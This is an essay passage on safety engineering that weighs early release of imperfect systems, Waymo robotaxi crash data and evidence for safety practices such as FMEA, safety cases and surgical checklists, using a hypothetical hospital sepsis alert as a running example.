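An organisation can use ALARP to decide when it may stop improving a system, but ALARP gives less guidance on whether to release an imperfect system now or wait until it is better. In *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Groves (2017) compared allowing automated cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives over 30 years under every combination of assumptions they tried, in many cases more than half a million.

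The same reasoning applies to the sepsis alert. At the audited response rate, it gets timely help to about 96 more patients a year than staff would manage alone. If the hospital waited two years for a version that met the 88% target, about 192 more patients would be treated late in the meantime. The harm from the delay is easy to overlook because nobody would report these cases as incidents involving an alert that was switched off.

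The weak point of the argument is its assumption that someone can know the cars are 10% safer before releasing them. Road deaths are so rare that, at the American rate of one per 74 million miles, it would take roughly 20 billion miles of driving to distinguish cars that are 10% less deadly from average ones. In practice, a regulator that adopted the early policy would rely on simulations and counts of minor crashes, and might release cars that were 10% worse.

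### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's robotaxis provide the best real test so far. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, compared the robotaxis' crashes with those of human drivers. The cars drove the 56.7 million miles without a human at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. Waymo updates the comparison on its website as the mileage grows.

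| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Crashes with a suspected serious injury or death | 85% |
| Crashes that injured a pedestrian | 92% |
| Crashes that injured a cyclist | 82% |
| Crashes between vehicles at junctions that injured someone | 96% |

The result for serious injuries is based on very few crashes, and its 95% confidence interval is 39% to 99%. Even 39% would be a large improvement.

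The measured safety improvement depends on the human benchmark. Waymo has to report even minor crashes, while human drivers often don't call the police, so the researchers adjusted the human figures for unreported injury crashes. If a third of those crashes go unreported, an 80% reduction against the adjusted figure would be a 70% reduction against police records. The adjustment is reasonable and doesn't change the conclusion. The researchers also limited the human figures to the areas where Waymo operates and to ordinary streets, because motorways have fewer crashes per mile.

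Another doubt is whether Waymo's cars are safer because of the software or because they are new and have automatic emergency braking. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, looked at liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models with modern safety equipment. New equipment therefore explains little of the difference. Both studies come from Waymo or its partner, but outsiders can check much of the crash data because Waymo must report it to the federal regulator.

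Waymo's 56.7 million miles are too few to show that its rate of deaths is below the national average. Over that distance, average American drivers would be expected to be in fewer than one fatal crash, and nearly half the time they would be in none. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 220 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower. With one death, it would need about 350 million. Even then, the national average would be a poor benchmark, because it includes fast rural roads that the robotaxis did not use.

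Waymo's record is strong evidence that keeping its cars off the streets where they drove would have led to more injuries. It is much weaker evidence for releasing cars that are only 10% safer than human drivers, because Waymo tested for years with human drivers on board, and its cars seem to have been far more than 10% safer when it removed those drivers.

### Who carries the new risk

Cars that crash less often can also introduce new dangers. Waymo's cars have illegally passed school buses, but this comparison would count those violations only if a car hit someone. Koopman and Widen's objection to judging safety by net risk therefore still applies, however good the average becomes.

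If a safety measure moves the same hazard to other people, as when a fan blows fumes out of a workshop and into the street, Britain's HSE subtracts the new harm from the benefit. If the measure creates a different hazard, the organisation has to control that one separately. Suppose nurses who hurry to answer sepsis alerts leave frail patients alone, and some of those patients fall. The hospital has to reduce the risk of falls, perhaps by having a second nurse stay on the ward, rather than simply setting the falls against the sepsis deaths it prevents. HSE would reject the upgrade only if the remaining danger from falls were greater than the danger from sepsis that the upgrade removes.

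Early release can also damage trust. Cruise's robotaxi business never recovered from the San Francisco collision and the false report that followed, which ended any chance that its later cars would save lives.

A hospital can estimate how much this matters. Suppose it introduces the present alert now and helps 96 more patients a year for two years. The false alarms irritate the nurses, who then distrust the better version when it arrives, so that version helps 100 patients a year instead of 140. The early start helped 192 patients, but the distrust means 40 fewer are helped each year, so about five years after the better version arrives, the hospital would have done better to wait. If the distrust fades within a year or two, releasing the alert early still helps more patients overall. The objection is therefore serious, but it mostly supports starting carefully, on one or two wards and with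 honest reports of what goes wrong.

### Do safety practices work?

The benefit discussed so far comes from a measure that directly changes what happens to patients. Much of what safety engineers do, such as hazard analysis and audits, affects harm less directly. In *Safety Work Versus the Safety of Work*, Rae and Provan (2019) argue that an organisation can do a great deal of safety work, meaning activity carried out in the name of safety, without affecting whether people get hurt. Safety work also reassures managers that they care about safety, satisfies the company's own rules and impresses outsiders, so the company has reasons to continue it even if it prevents no accidents.

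For example, a hospital could hold a monthly meeting about its sepsis alert, keep the hazard log up to date and pass every inspection. These activities don't make patients safer unless they lead someone to reassign a nurse, change a threshold or rewrite code.

The evidence on the main practices is thin:

- For hazard analysis, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2009) asked two hospital teams to carry out an FMEA of the same drug treatment, in *Is Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Reliable?* Only 17% of the failures they identified were common to both teams. Each team may have found real hazards, but neither list was close to complete.
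- Safety management systems have a somewhat better record. Robson, Clarke and colleagues (2007) reviewed studies of them in workplaces, in *The Effectiveness of Occupational Health and Safety Management System Interventions*. Most results were favourable, but the studies were too few and too weak for the reviewers to recommend for or against the systems.
- For safety cases, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017) surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed practitioners in a report for NASA, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*. They set out evidence for and against seven claimed benefits. Much of it consists of experience and expert opinion, which cannot show how many accidents the same companies would have had without safety cases.

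A safety practice may work even if no study has shown a benefit, because the effect is hard to measure. Serious accidents are rare, companies that adopt one safety practice usually adopt several, and regulators often require a practice everywhere at once, which leaves no comparison group.

Surgical checklists have better evidence behind them, but that evidence also shows that a practice can lose its effect. Before an operation, the team uses the checklist to confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity and allergies. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, studied eight hospitals around the world. After the hospitals introduced the checklist, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11% to 7%. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists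 in Ontario, Canada*, then examined 101 hospitals. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be chance, although the hospitals reported using the checklist almost every time.

The first study had no control group, so something else may have caused part of the improvement. Ontario's hospitals also had fewer deaths to prevent. But some teams quite possibly ticked the boxes without having the conversation, which is the gap between safety work and safety that Rae and Provan describe.

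### How to test a practice

A hospital group could test a safety practice the way researchers test a treatment. Suppose 20 hospitals plan to adopt a formal hazard analysis for their sepsis alerts. They can't all start at once, so they draw lots for the order, and four start every three months. At each stage, researchers compare the hospitals that have done the analysis with those still waiting. Deaths would be too rare to measure, so the researchers would instead measure the share of correct alerts that staff act on in time. They should also record what each hospital changed, because an analysis that led to no changes can't have caused an improvement.

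Researchers could also test hazard analysis methods without waiting for accidents. They could give the original design documents of an older device, whose problems are now well known, to teams who have never worked with it. Some teams would use STPA, some FMEA, and some an unstructured discussion of the same length. The best method would find most of the problems that later occurred without also listing hundreds that never did.

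Until such results exist, it can still be reasonable to use an unproven practice. A hazard analysis that takes five people two days might cost £5,000. With the values used above, that is justified if the analysis has at least a 1 in 1,500 chance of preventing one death. The sepsis analysis found a case in which a patient gets no second score, which could plausibly be fatal. The case is much weaker for a practice that takes nurses away from patients, or that lets managers put off a safeguard known to work.

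A hospital can start with its existing records by counting how many hazard log entries led to a change in software, staffing or ward routines. If none have after two years, it should use the time spent on the log for something else.
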